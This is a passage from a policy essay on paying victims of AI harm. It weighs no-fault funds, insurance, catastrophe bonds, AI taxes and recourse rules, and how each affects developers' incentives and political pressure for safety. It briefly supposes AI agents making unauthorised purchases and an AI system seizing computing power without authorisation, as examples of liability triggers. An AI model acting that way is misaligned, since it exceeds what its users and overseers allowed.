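Victims claiming from a no-fault fund don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they still have to show that AI caused the harm. This is easy when an agent buys something without permission, because the account records the purchase. It is much harder when someone becomes depressed after months of talking to a chatbot, or when someone who is already ill follows a chatbot's advice and gets worse.

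Tran gives several reasons why causation is hard to prove in AI cases. Even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. Models also change over time, and several companies may have contributed to one product. In the patient's case, the mistake could have come from the original model, the deployer's instructions or an error in the medical records.

The vaccine programme makes proof easier with a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. An AI fund could use similar presumptions, but it would then pay for some injuries that AI didn't cause.

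Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot suffer a listed injury each year, and the chatbot causes 300 of those injuries. The fund pays each user $100,000 and charges the developer for all of it. If the developer halves the harm its chatbot causes, it will face 150 fewer claims and save $15 million a year, which equals the harm it prevented. The presumption therefore doesn't weaken its incentive to take care. But the developer also pays $70 million a year for injuries it didn't cause, which might lead it to withdraw a useful product.

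The incentive is much weaker if the fund can't tell which developer's model was responsible. It could still pay the victims, but if it divided the cost among developers by market share, most of the saving from a safer model would go to competitors. Records of which model took each action would solve this problem for many harms caused by AI agents.

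## Insurers as a check on the firms they cover

An insurer usually loses money when claims rise, unlike the administrator of a compensation fund. So although insurance weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm, it gives the insurer a reason to make the firm safer. Whether harm rises or falls overall depends on how much the insurer does to reduce it.

### How an insurer can restore the incentive

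Suppose a business runs an AI agent with access to its customers' accounts, and each year there is a 10% chance that the agent causes a $1 million liability claim. Requiring employees to approve the agent's riskier actions would cost $20,000 a year and reduce the chance to 5%. This would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so an uninsured business that could afford to pay the claim would require approval, but a business with full cover at a flat premium would not.

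A retention restores some of the incentive. If the business must pay the first $100,000 of any claim, the approvals save it $5,000 a year, which is still too little to justify them. The retention would have to exceed $400,000 to make them worthwhile, and a business that could comfortably lose that much would have less need for insurance.

The insurer can also offer a discount to businesses that use the approvals. With the $100,000 retention, it expects to pay $90,000 a year without the approvals and $45,000 with them. If the discount is more than $15,000, a business that uses them saves money overall. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests linking AI developers' premiums to safety standards and certification in this way.

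An insurer can also refuse to pay unless the business took an agreed precaution. If the approvals were a condition of cover, a business that dropped them would face an expected loss of $100,000 a year on top of its premium.

To offer discounts and set conditions, insurers need to know what the business is doing, so they inspect it. An inspection that costs $10,000 a year is worthwhile if it protects a $45,000 saving. For a shop whose claims would be a tenth as large, it would protect only $4,500, so the insurer would probably send a questionnaire instead. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

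Insurers can turn away the most dangerous customers. This can be a severe penalty because, as CSIS points out, businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they are insured. But turning a customer away has little effect if another insurer will accept them.

Finally, insurers can pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. Suppose $2 million of research would lower the expected claims of 1,000 businesses by $5,000 a year each. An insurer that covered all of them would recover its money in about five months, while one that covered 20 of them would need 20 years. Car insurers solved this problem by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

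### Whether insurers do this in practice

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, compares insurers to regulators who set standards and monitor conduct. Trout summarises their explanation of why an insurer would want to reduce the risks it covers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out on any claim it prevents. Reducing risk also lets it charge less than its competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. Car insurers even lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

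Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. Insurers may also underprice risk to gain market share.

Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting retentions among insurers' tools, because the part of a loss that a firm keeps is uninsured. Their objection seems right in the example above, where the business had an incentive worth $50,000 before it bought the policy and the retention preserves $5,000 of it. Trout replies that even small retentions can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

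Liability insurers can also reduce claims by helping customers avoid or win lawsuits. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh of insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims. The insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating workers fairly.

Much of the evidence that insurers reduce harm is historical. Trout credits them with contributing to a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, and to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. But machinery, roads and medicine were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed.

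Studies of particular methods are more persuasive. In one that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so reckless drivers might respond less. Fuel tanks in Michigan also leaked less after their owners began paying risk-based premiums. But in some studies of pollution insurance, firms with cover for small, frequent spills became more careless, while cover for catastrophic spills seemed to reduce harm.

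### When insurance might make AI safer

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to explain why insurers reduce harm in some industries and increase it in others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. Trout says that AIUC did not fund the research and that the work was finished before Trout joined.

Trout first considers how far firms' care falls short of the ideal. If firms were already careful enough, insurers could at best keep them that way. Trout thinks frontier developers fall well short, partly because they are racing for market share and partly because a developer's competitors get much of the benefit from any safety research it pays for. A serious accident at one developer could also turn the public against the whole industry, so each developer gains from the others' caution and has an incentive to spend less on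 its own. These problems are worst for catastrophes that hurt bystanders.

Trout finds that insurers make more effort when they face large losses. An insurer facing small losses can sell policies cheaply, wait for claims and adjust its prices, but one that could be bankrupted by a single claim has to study the risk beforehand. Insurers also do more when they specialise in one industry, and when they have few competitors to undercut them after they have paid for research.

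This leads Trout to compare two ways in which lawmakers could make AI insurance compulsory:

| Feature | Mandate Trout expects to achieve little | Mandate Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
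| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for listed dangers, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Insuring through the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

The broad mandate would probably bring AIUC more customers than the narrow one, so Trout's preference doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

The ban on subsidiaries matters because many large companies own a captive, an insurer that covers only its parent. A captive has little independence, so it is unlikely to tell its parent to delay a profitable model.

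No ordinary insurer is likely to sell a $2 billion policy. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that they probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. For larger amounts, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If developers refused, the government could make insurers cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

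A mutual would have a reason to invest in safety, because its members would keep the savings. But with a $2 billion limit, it would save nothing by preventing losses above that amount, so the limit would restrict its incentive just as a $2 billion liability cap restricts a developer's. Most of the pressure to prevent a $10 billion accident would still have to come from the developer's own liability for the other $8 billion, if it had the money to pay. Trout suspects that beyond a certain size of loss, insurers and developers would do little more about safety, but does not estimate that size.

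The liability rule also affects a mutual's incentives. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm against the rest of its industry. A mutual that covered every frontier developer could keep claims down by making sure each developer met the industry's usual standard, and might resist research that would raise that standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which better safety lowers claims and a low industry standard is no defence.

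### The nuclear industry's mutual

Trout's main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by US nuclear operators. They created it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they realised that one company's mistake could ruin public trust in all of them. To buy a NEIL policy, an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. NEIL uses the inspections to set premiums.

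INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it has also used the government's power. In one case it got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the federal nuclear regulator. The leak worked because the regulator can revoke licences. A mutual for AI developers would have a weaker threat in a country where developers don't need a licence.

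Another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, now employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for riskier ones. It covered operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened. Trout takes this as some evidence that mutuals work better than insurers owned by investors. But one accident doesn't reveal how many others the earlier insurer prevented, and federal regulation also became stricter after 1979.

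The nuclear record suggests that shared liability isn't enough to make companies police one another. Congress added the Price-Anderson Act's shared pool in 1975, but operators didn't set up INPO or NEIL until after Three Mile Island. AI developers might likewise wait for a disaster before cooperating, which is a good reason to require them to insure in advance.

NEIL mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, while an AI mutual would mostly cover harm to third parties, where moral hazard tends to be worse. US electricity companies also had little reason to hide safety methods from one another, because most had a local monopoly when they founded INPO. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a mutual's safety inspector might see plans that would be useful to a competitor.

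### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging but probably closer precedent. In a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI through liability and insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies more secure. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and they set shallow security requirements that they enforced inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the criminals attacking their customers.

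Insurers also sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, some provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had hired them, because a written report might later help prove negligence. Trout accepts this criticism and thinks only a change in the law, such as requiring companies to disclose breaches, can fix the problem.

But Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Cyber insurers have also made money. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, those in the US paid out only about 32% of premiums in claims, according to figures in Trout's longer paper.

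Those profits are weak evidence that insurers made anyone safer. An insurer can profit by charging every company of the same size the same high premium, without rewarding the careful ones. Cyber insurers also limited their losses through low policy limits and exclusions. For example, the drug company Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled with Merck in January 2024 after a dispute that lasted years.

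Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same difficulty telling careful companies from careless ones. Trout replies that even crude premiums would slow deployment, and in doing so largely concedes that insurers would have this difficulty.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report by Trout and 36 co-authors from insurers, AI companies and research organisations. Silent exposure comes from older policies that cover AI agents unintentionally, without mentioning AI or charging for it. A business with such a policy pays the same premium whether it supervises its agents closely or lets them run unattended, so moral hazard is likely to be strong if the business knows it is covered.

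Insurers may also be underestimating the danger. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI from coverage. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use them. In July, the company that writes many of the industry's standard forms confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

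An AI exclusion ends the moral hazard from silent cover, because the business must then pay for its own mistakes. But it also removes the insurer's reason to check on the business, and people the business harms can be compensated only if it has enough money. Broad exclusions also apply however careful the business is. One filed by the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved.

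A small market for dedicated AI cover is growing alongside the exclusions:

| Insurer | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed level, such as a maximum error rate |
| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million for problems such as false output and poor performance |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million for companies whose AI agents meet its safety standard |
| AXA XL | Extra cyber cover for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for those that use services such as ChatGPT |

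These policies come closer to the kind of insurance Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, and to undergo tests by outside evaluators every three months. A company that both writes the standard and sells the insurance has mixed incentives, because an easy standard attracts customers but a strict one reduces claims.

CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards. The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and sponsored the CSIS research. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five licensed organisations from July 2027. Companies could volunteer to be checked, and courts would give the results some weight if someone later sued. The checks would help insurers see what their customers are doing, provided the licensed organisations didn't compete for business by being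 lenient.

The largest developers remain mostly uninsured. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is far less than the claims it could face, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. As long as developers can pay claims themselves, being uninsured largely preserves their incentive to prevent harm, but nobody outside these companies has both billions of dollars at stake and a contractual right to inspect their models.

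Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The report advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at these suppliers for now. That would protect insurers but leave businesses uninsured against the failures they can do least to prevent. A business's contract with the developer might also limit its compensation to a year's fees.

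Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies are already paying some claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS doesn't dispute that this could happen, but notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic, estimating that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on standards and data.

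### Pricing a risk without a record of losses

Insurers normally base prices on past claims. That works badly for AI agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, claims from two years ago would involve agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can.

Testing can replace some of the missing data. Suppose an agent will process 100,000 refunds a year, and tests show that it makes a mistake in one of every 2,000, at an average cost of $200. The insurer can expect 50 mistakes, costing $10,000. If a new version makes a mistake in only one of every 5,000, the expected cost falls to $4,000, and the insurer can lower the premium before anyone has filed a claim. Premiums based on tests can therefore reward care sooner than premiums based on past accidents could.

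Rare disasters are much harder to test for. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, an insurer would need to see it complete about three million tasks without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Trout argues that insurers can price rare disasters surprisingly well once they know they are covering them. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience showed that the insurers were closer. But insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure, so the high accident rate implied by their premiums may have reflected caution rather than knowledge.

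Insurers have done much worse with dangers they overlooked. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, after which many excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Silent AI cover looks uncomfortably similar to terrorism cover before the attacks, since insurers are carrying a risk that most of them have not priced.

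Trout suggests requiring insurers to work through imagined AI disasters, much as the US terrorism insurance programme does for attacks. The exercise could show insurers which policies would pay out, though it wouldn't give them reliable probabilities.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors could provide some of the cover that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them yearly interest. If a specified AI disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards compensation. Because the money is already set aside, payment doesn't depend on whether the developer stays in business.

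The cover would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the value of the cover each year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only 5% of a $10 billion loss, although AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to several billion dollars.

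A bond with a fixed interest rate would create the same moral hazard as flat-premium insurance. The AI Frontiers proposal would instead adjust each developer's rate using an independent index of its safety practices. This could be a strong incentive because investors charge much more than the expected loss for taking on risk. Suppose a developer with $100 million of cover pays 12% a year, with 2% covering the expected loss and the other 10%, five times as much, compensating investors for the risk. If the developer halved the risk and investors used the same formula, its rate would fall to 6%, saving it $6 million a year, while the bond's expected annual payout would fall by only $1 million.

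That depends on investors trusting the index, which doesn't exist yet. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have developed tests that could contribute to one. But a bondholder is less able than an insurer to inspect a developer, so an index that rewarded good paperwork would give developers a reason to produce it.

The event that triggers payment also affects the incentive to prevent harm. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, the payout is tied to what the developer owes, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would be quicker to confirm, but the payout might not match the harm done. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless competitor.

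AI bonds also have a disadvantage that hurricane bonds mostly avoid. A hurricane has little effect on the wider stock market, while an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as bondholders lost their money. Some investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, but others would demand a higher return or stay away. AI Frontiers says that weak demand could be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It could also mean that investors, like insurers, don't know how to estimate the risk.

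## Effects on public and political pressure

Developers face political pressure from voters and lawmakers, as well as financial pressure from insurers and investors. A promise of compensation could weaken the political pressure if people who expect to be paid ask for less prevention, or if lawmakers find that paying people for harm wins more votes than preventing it.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of a county's vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on the vote.

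Yet preparedness was very good value. They estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. They also calculate that about $27,000 of relief won the president's party one extra vote. The same money spent on preparedness would have prevented roughly $400,000 of damage and won no votes. The $15 figure is an average for past projects, so the next project might prevent less, but even a much lower return could justify its cost.

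Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris had no measurable effect. This suggests that a politician could gain more from a fund that sends money to people harmed by AI than from an agency that inspects models.

Spending changed as these incentives would lead us to expect. Between the election cycles that ended in 1988 and 2004, relief spending rose from $5 to $68 per person, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53. But the government also turned its attention to terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If we include fire department grants, most of which were related to terrorism, preparedness spending rose to $3.55.

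### What voters say they want

Voters may care about prevention even if they don't reward it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain them.

They also asked people how likely they would be to vote to re-elect an imaginary governor. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

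Supporting a hypothetical governor commits people to nothing, but voters have also backed preparedness spending in real referendums. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums since 1990 in which legislatures asked voters to approve spending specifically on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine, a slightly higher rate than for referendums in general. Supporters may have timed some of these votes to follow a disaster, when they expected to win.

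The two studies can be reconciled because people in the survey knew what the governor had spent on prevention, while most voters never hear about a flood wall that worked. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

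Neither study directly tests whether a promise of relief makes people want less prevention, but one part of the survey comes fairly close. People who had read only reasons for prevention scored 0.80 out of 1 on a scale of support for putting prevention first, while those who had also read reasons for relief scored 0.72. Reading the reasons for relief seems to have weakened support for prevention, but only modestly.

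### How Congress raised flood premiums and then retreated

Compensation can also create a group of people who will fight to keep it. Klein argues in *The National Flood Insurance Program at Fifty* (2019) that Congress meant below-cost flood insurance to last only until state and local governments restricted building in risky areas. More than four decades later, about 1.1 million policyholders, or 19% of the total, still paid subsidised premiums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Efforts to Delay the Gradual Elimination of Flood Insurance Premium Subsidies* (2014).

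In July 2012 Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act to move these owners towards full premiums. Premiums for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded properties would rise by 25% a year. Owners could keep the subsidy on a main home, but a buyer would immediately pay the full rate.

The rule on sales made it harder to sell houses in flood zones (Strell 2014, *Responding to Concerns About Affordability, Congress Pulls the Plug*). Owners complained about unaffordable premiums and falling property values. Even Representative Maxine Waters, one of the two lawmakers the Act was named after, joined the protests. Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey a few months after the Act passed, so some owners faced higher premiums while still recovering.

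In March 2014 the House voted 306 to 91 to undo much of the reform. ProPublica's *House Vote 91* shows that 180 Democrats and 126 Republicans voted in favour. The Senate agreed by 72 to 22. The new law let buyers keep the subsidy, refunded the extra premiums owners had paid because they had lost it, and limited most premium increases to 18% a year. It also added a yearly surcharge of $25 for main homes and $250 for other properties, regardless of flood risk.

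Conservatives and environmentalists both opposed the retreat from flood insurance reform. Heritage Action (2014), a conservative group, pointed to the flood program's debt of more than $24 billion. The League of Conservation Voters warned in *Undermining Flood Insurance Reform* (2014) that the law would encourage more building on floodplains.

The owners may have won because each had far more at stake than each taxpayer did. If the subsidy was worth $3,000 a year to each of the 1.1 million owners, and 150 million taxpayers shared the cost equally, each taxpayer would pay $22 a year. An owner would have a strong reason to call a member of Congress, while few taxpayers would notice the cost.

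Many owners also had a reasonable complaint, because they had already paid the previous owner for the subsidy through the price of the house. If buyers expect a subsidy of $3,000 a year to last forever, it can add about $60,000 to the price at an interest rate of 5%. Removing it would then cost the current owner about $60,000, even though they may have gained nothing from it.

The retreat was only partial. Owners who let their policies lapse could still lose the subsidy, and premiums on some older properties could still rise by 25% a year. The gradual increases that FEMA began in 2021 have lasted longer than the 2012 reforms did, which suggests that Congress finds it easier to withdraw a subsidy slowly than all at once.

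If the government sold AI developers cheap insurance against catastrophes, it could expect similar resistance to raising the price. Developers have far fewer votes than homeowners but can afford more lobbyists. Businesses that relied on cheap AI services might oppose an increase too. Investors would have paid more for AI shares because of the subsidy, and would lose money if it ended.

### Experiments on compensation and support for restrictions

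Trade policy is a closer test of whether compensation reduces demand for prevention. When imports threaten jobs, a government can keep the imports out with tariffs or help the workers who lose their jobs. A tariff prevents the job losses, so it is roughly comparable to a limit on AI deployment.

The United States has long helped workers hurt by trade through Trade Adjustment Assistance. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc found that counties with a history of successful applications to the programme made fewer demands for protection from imports, after accounting for how badly trade had hurt them. Those counties may have differed in other ways, but a 2014 experiment by Ehrlich and Hearn, *Does Compensating the Losers Increase Support for Trade*, gave similar results. Dür, Huber and Mateo (2026), in *Compensating the losers*, cite it among the work suggesting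 that compensation can make people more willing to accept trade.

However, many countries that offered compensation still saw a political backlash against trade. Dür and colleagues suggest that the payments may have been too small or that people wanted a different kind of help. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if Trade Adjustment Assistance was supposed to buy support for trade, it failed. Both sides could be right, since a programme can reduce demands for tariffs in some counties without building support for trade nationwide.

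People may be more willing to accept compensation when the threat comes from machines. In a US survey experiment, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that domestic automation led people to give redistribution more weight relative to restrictions, while globalisation shifted them much more towards restrictions. This shows which remedy people prefer, but not that offering them money makes them drop their demand for restrictions.

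The largest of these experiments on AI had mixed results. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some people read an invented political statement about AI and automation. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

| Statement | What it promised | Change in the share wanting intervention |
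|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | To promote AI and automation | Down 2.6 percentage points |
| Pessimistic | To protect workers | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Balanced | To promote the technology and protect workers | Up 4.0 percentage points |

The second and third statements increased demand for intervention. If a promise of protection made people complacent, we might expect them to reduce it. But the statements also warned that AI could destroy jobs, and that warning may have outweighed any reassurance from the promise.

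Like the optimistic statement, the balanced one made people about three percentage points less likely to say they would sign a petition on the subject, even though it made them more likely to want the government to act. Lawmakers probably notice petitions and protests more than private opinions, so this could weaken political pressure even while support for intervention grows.

A better test would describe the same AI danger to all participants, promise half of them full compensation, and ask them all how strictly the government should inspect AI models. The promise would then be the only difference between the groups. Researchers should also test accidents separately from job losses, because people may accept money for a lost job more readily than for an injury.

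### Taxing AI to support workers

Several members of Congress want AI companies to pay for the jobs their products might displace. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax either the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that a company's models process or its revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. The tax would start at 2% of the value of the tokens or 3% of revenue, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

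Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public wealth fund instead. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to hand over half their stock. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as direct payments to Americans. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person if it were all paid in cash.

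A tax on AI use makes wider deployment more expensive, whereas funding income support from general taxation does not. But the starting rates would barely slow deployment. Suppose a business can replace an employee who costs $60,000 a year with AI services that cost $40,000. A 3% tax, passed on in full, would add $1,200 to the cost of the AI, so the business would still save $18,800. The tax would need to reach 50% to remove the whole saving.

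Like a compensation fund's levy on use, the tax does not vary with the harm each use causes. A hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay the same rate as a call centre that uses it to replace its staff. Linking the rate to unemployment gives AI companies a shared reason to avoid mass job losses, but if one company caused them, its competitors would pay the higher tax too. The rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

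The source of the money could also affect political pressure. If general taxation funded income support programmes, people who still had jobs would pay for them, so they might ask for slower AI deployment. If a tax on AI funded the programmes, their budget would rise and fall with AI use. Suppose the tax raised $15 billion a year and a new safety rule reduced AI use by 20%. The programmes would lose $3 billion a year, and the people who relied on them would have a reason to oppose the rule.

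The wealth fund could give the public an even stronger interest in the companies' success. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by about $100 per person. On the other hand, the public would bear half of any fall in share prices after a disaster, giving voters another reason to prevent one. But a small cut in this year's payment would be much easier to notice than a lower chance of disaster.

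### Whether buying acceptance is fair

It isn't necessarily bad if compensation makes people more willing to accept AI. Suppose a business saves $20,000 a year by replacing an employee with AI, and the employee's next job pays $15,000 a year less. If the employee receives $15,000 a year in compensation, they have no financial reason to object, and blocking the change would forfeit the remaining $5,000 a year.

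Now suppose the employee's next job pays $30,000 less. The change costs the employee more than it saves the business, but the business still goes ahead because it doesn't pay for the employee's loss. If taxpayers compensate the employee in full, the person who had the best reason to complain no longer has a reason to object. If the business has to pay the $30,000 instead, it keeps the employee. So income support is fair when it shares a real gain, but it can hide a loss when someone other than the business pays.

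The bargain also has to offer what people want. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes polling in which Americans preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income as a response to job loss. If work gives people status and company as well as income, a payment equal to their lost wages won't fully compensate them. On this point, the House bill, which would fund jobs, seems closer to what voters want than cash payments from a wealth fund.

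Payments for lost jobs don't help someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI cyberattack. If workers' groups stopped opposing AI once they had won income support, campaigns for safety rules could lose powerful allies. But people who felt secure about their income might have more time to worry about other dangers. We can't tell from the trade studies which is more likely, because they cover compensation and restrictions for the same kind of harm.

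Workers might also doubt that the payments would last. A later Congress could cut them in a single vote, even though the spread of AI through the economy could be very hard to reverse. The events of 2014 are somewhat reassuring because they show that people who receive a benefit can defend it. But those homeowners had estate agents and local governments on their side, and unemployed workers may have less influence.

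### How payouts can add to pressure

Compensation can also increase pressure for prevention, because it puts a price on harm that people might otherwise ignore. The flood program mostly covered its own costs until Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The Congressional Research Service reports that the program's later debts helped drive Congress to seek reform, and that subsidised older buildings accounted for a disproportionate share of flood losses. So the payouts created pressure for the 2012 law and helped show which subsidies to cut, though the owners later won back many of those subsidies. Michigan similarly switched to private insurance for fuel tanks after claims emptied its state fund.

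In both cases the pressure came late and arose from worries about money, which could lead lawmakers to cut payments to victims instead of preventing harm. A fund with enough money to pay every claim might never attract such attention.

Seeing harm may not be enough to make people support prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through natural disasters were no more willing to invest in preparedness than those who hadn't. But information about a project's cost and how much damage it would prevent did change people's support. Similarly, the total paid to victims of AI agents might influence voters less than evidence that agents with spending limits led to far fewer claims.

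A no-fault fund could easily fail to produce evidence of what a developer did wrong, because it can pay a victim without establishing fault. A lawsuit is slower and costs more, but it can force the developer to hand over its test results and internal messages. If the developer then settles in secret, the public may learn less than it would from a fund that publishes its claims.

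## Paying victims while keeping the incentive to prevent

Lawmakers can let an insurer or fund pay victims first and then recover the money from the company at fault, which is called a right of recourse. Victims don't have to wait for the dispute over blame to be settled, and the company at fault still pays in the end.

### Britain's rules for automated vehicles

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* takes this approach to self-driving cars. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people hurt, who don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was legally liable to them, such as the car's manufacturer.

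The Act also gives owners a reason to be careful. If an owner doesn't install a software update that they know, or should know, is critical to safety, and this causes a crash, the policy can exclude the owner's own injuries. The insurer must still pay a pedestrian hit by the car, but can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. Under a similar rule for AI, an insurer would compensate a hospital harmed by a business's outdated agent, then recover the money from the business.

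The more often insurers recover their money from the manufacturer, the more pressure it faces to prevent crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software fault causes 1,000 crashes a year, each costing an insurer £20,000, and the manufacturer could fix the fault for £5 million. If insurers recovered everything, the fix would save the manufacturer £20 million a year. But if proving the fault cost £30,000 per crash and insurers couldn't get that money back, none would pursue a claim. Motorists would then pay the £20 million through their premiums. Insurers could avoid this by sharing the cost of one investigation and claiming together.

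In *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims* (Hughes, 2026), Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact warns that motor insurers aren't yet ready for these recovery claims. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects causation to be harder to prove when the car's software, a person and the road conditions may all have contributed. According to Weightmans, another law firm, claims handlers will need sensor logs and software records just to tell whether the Act makes the insurer liable, but primary legislation doesn't cover how companies should preserve and share them.

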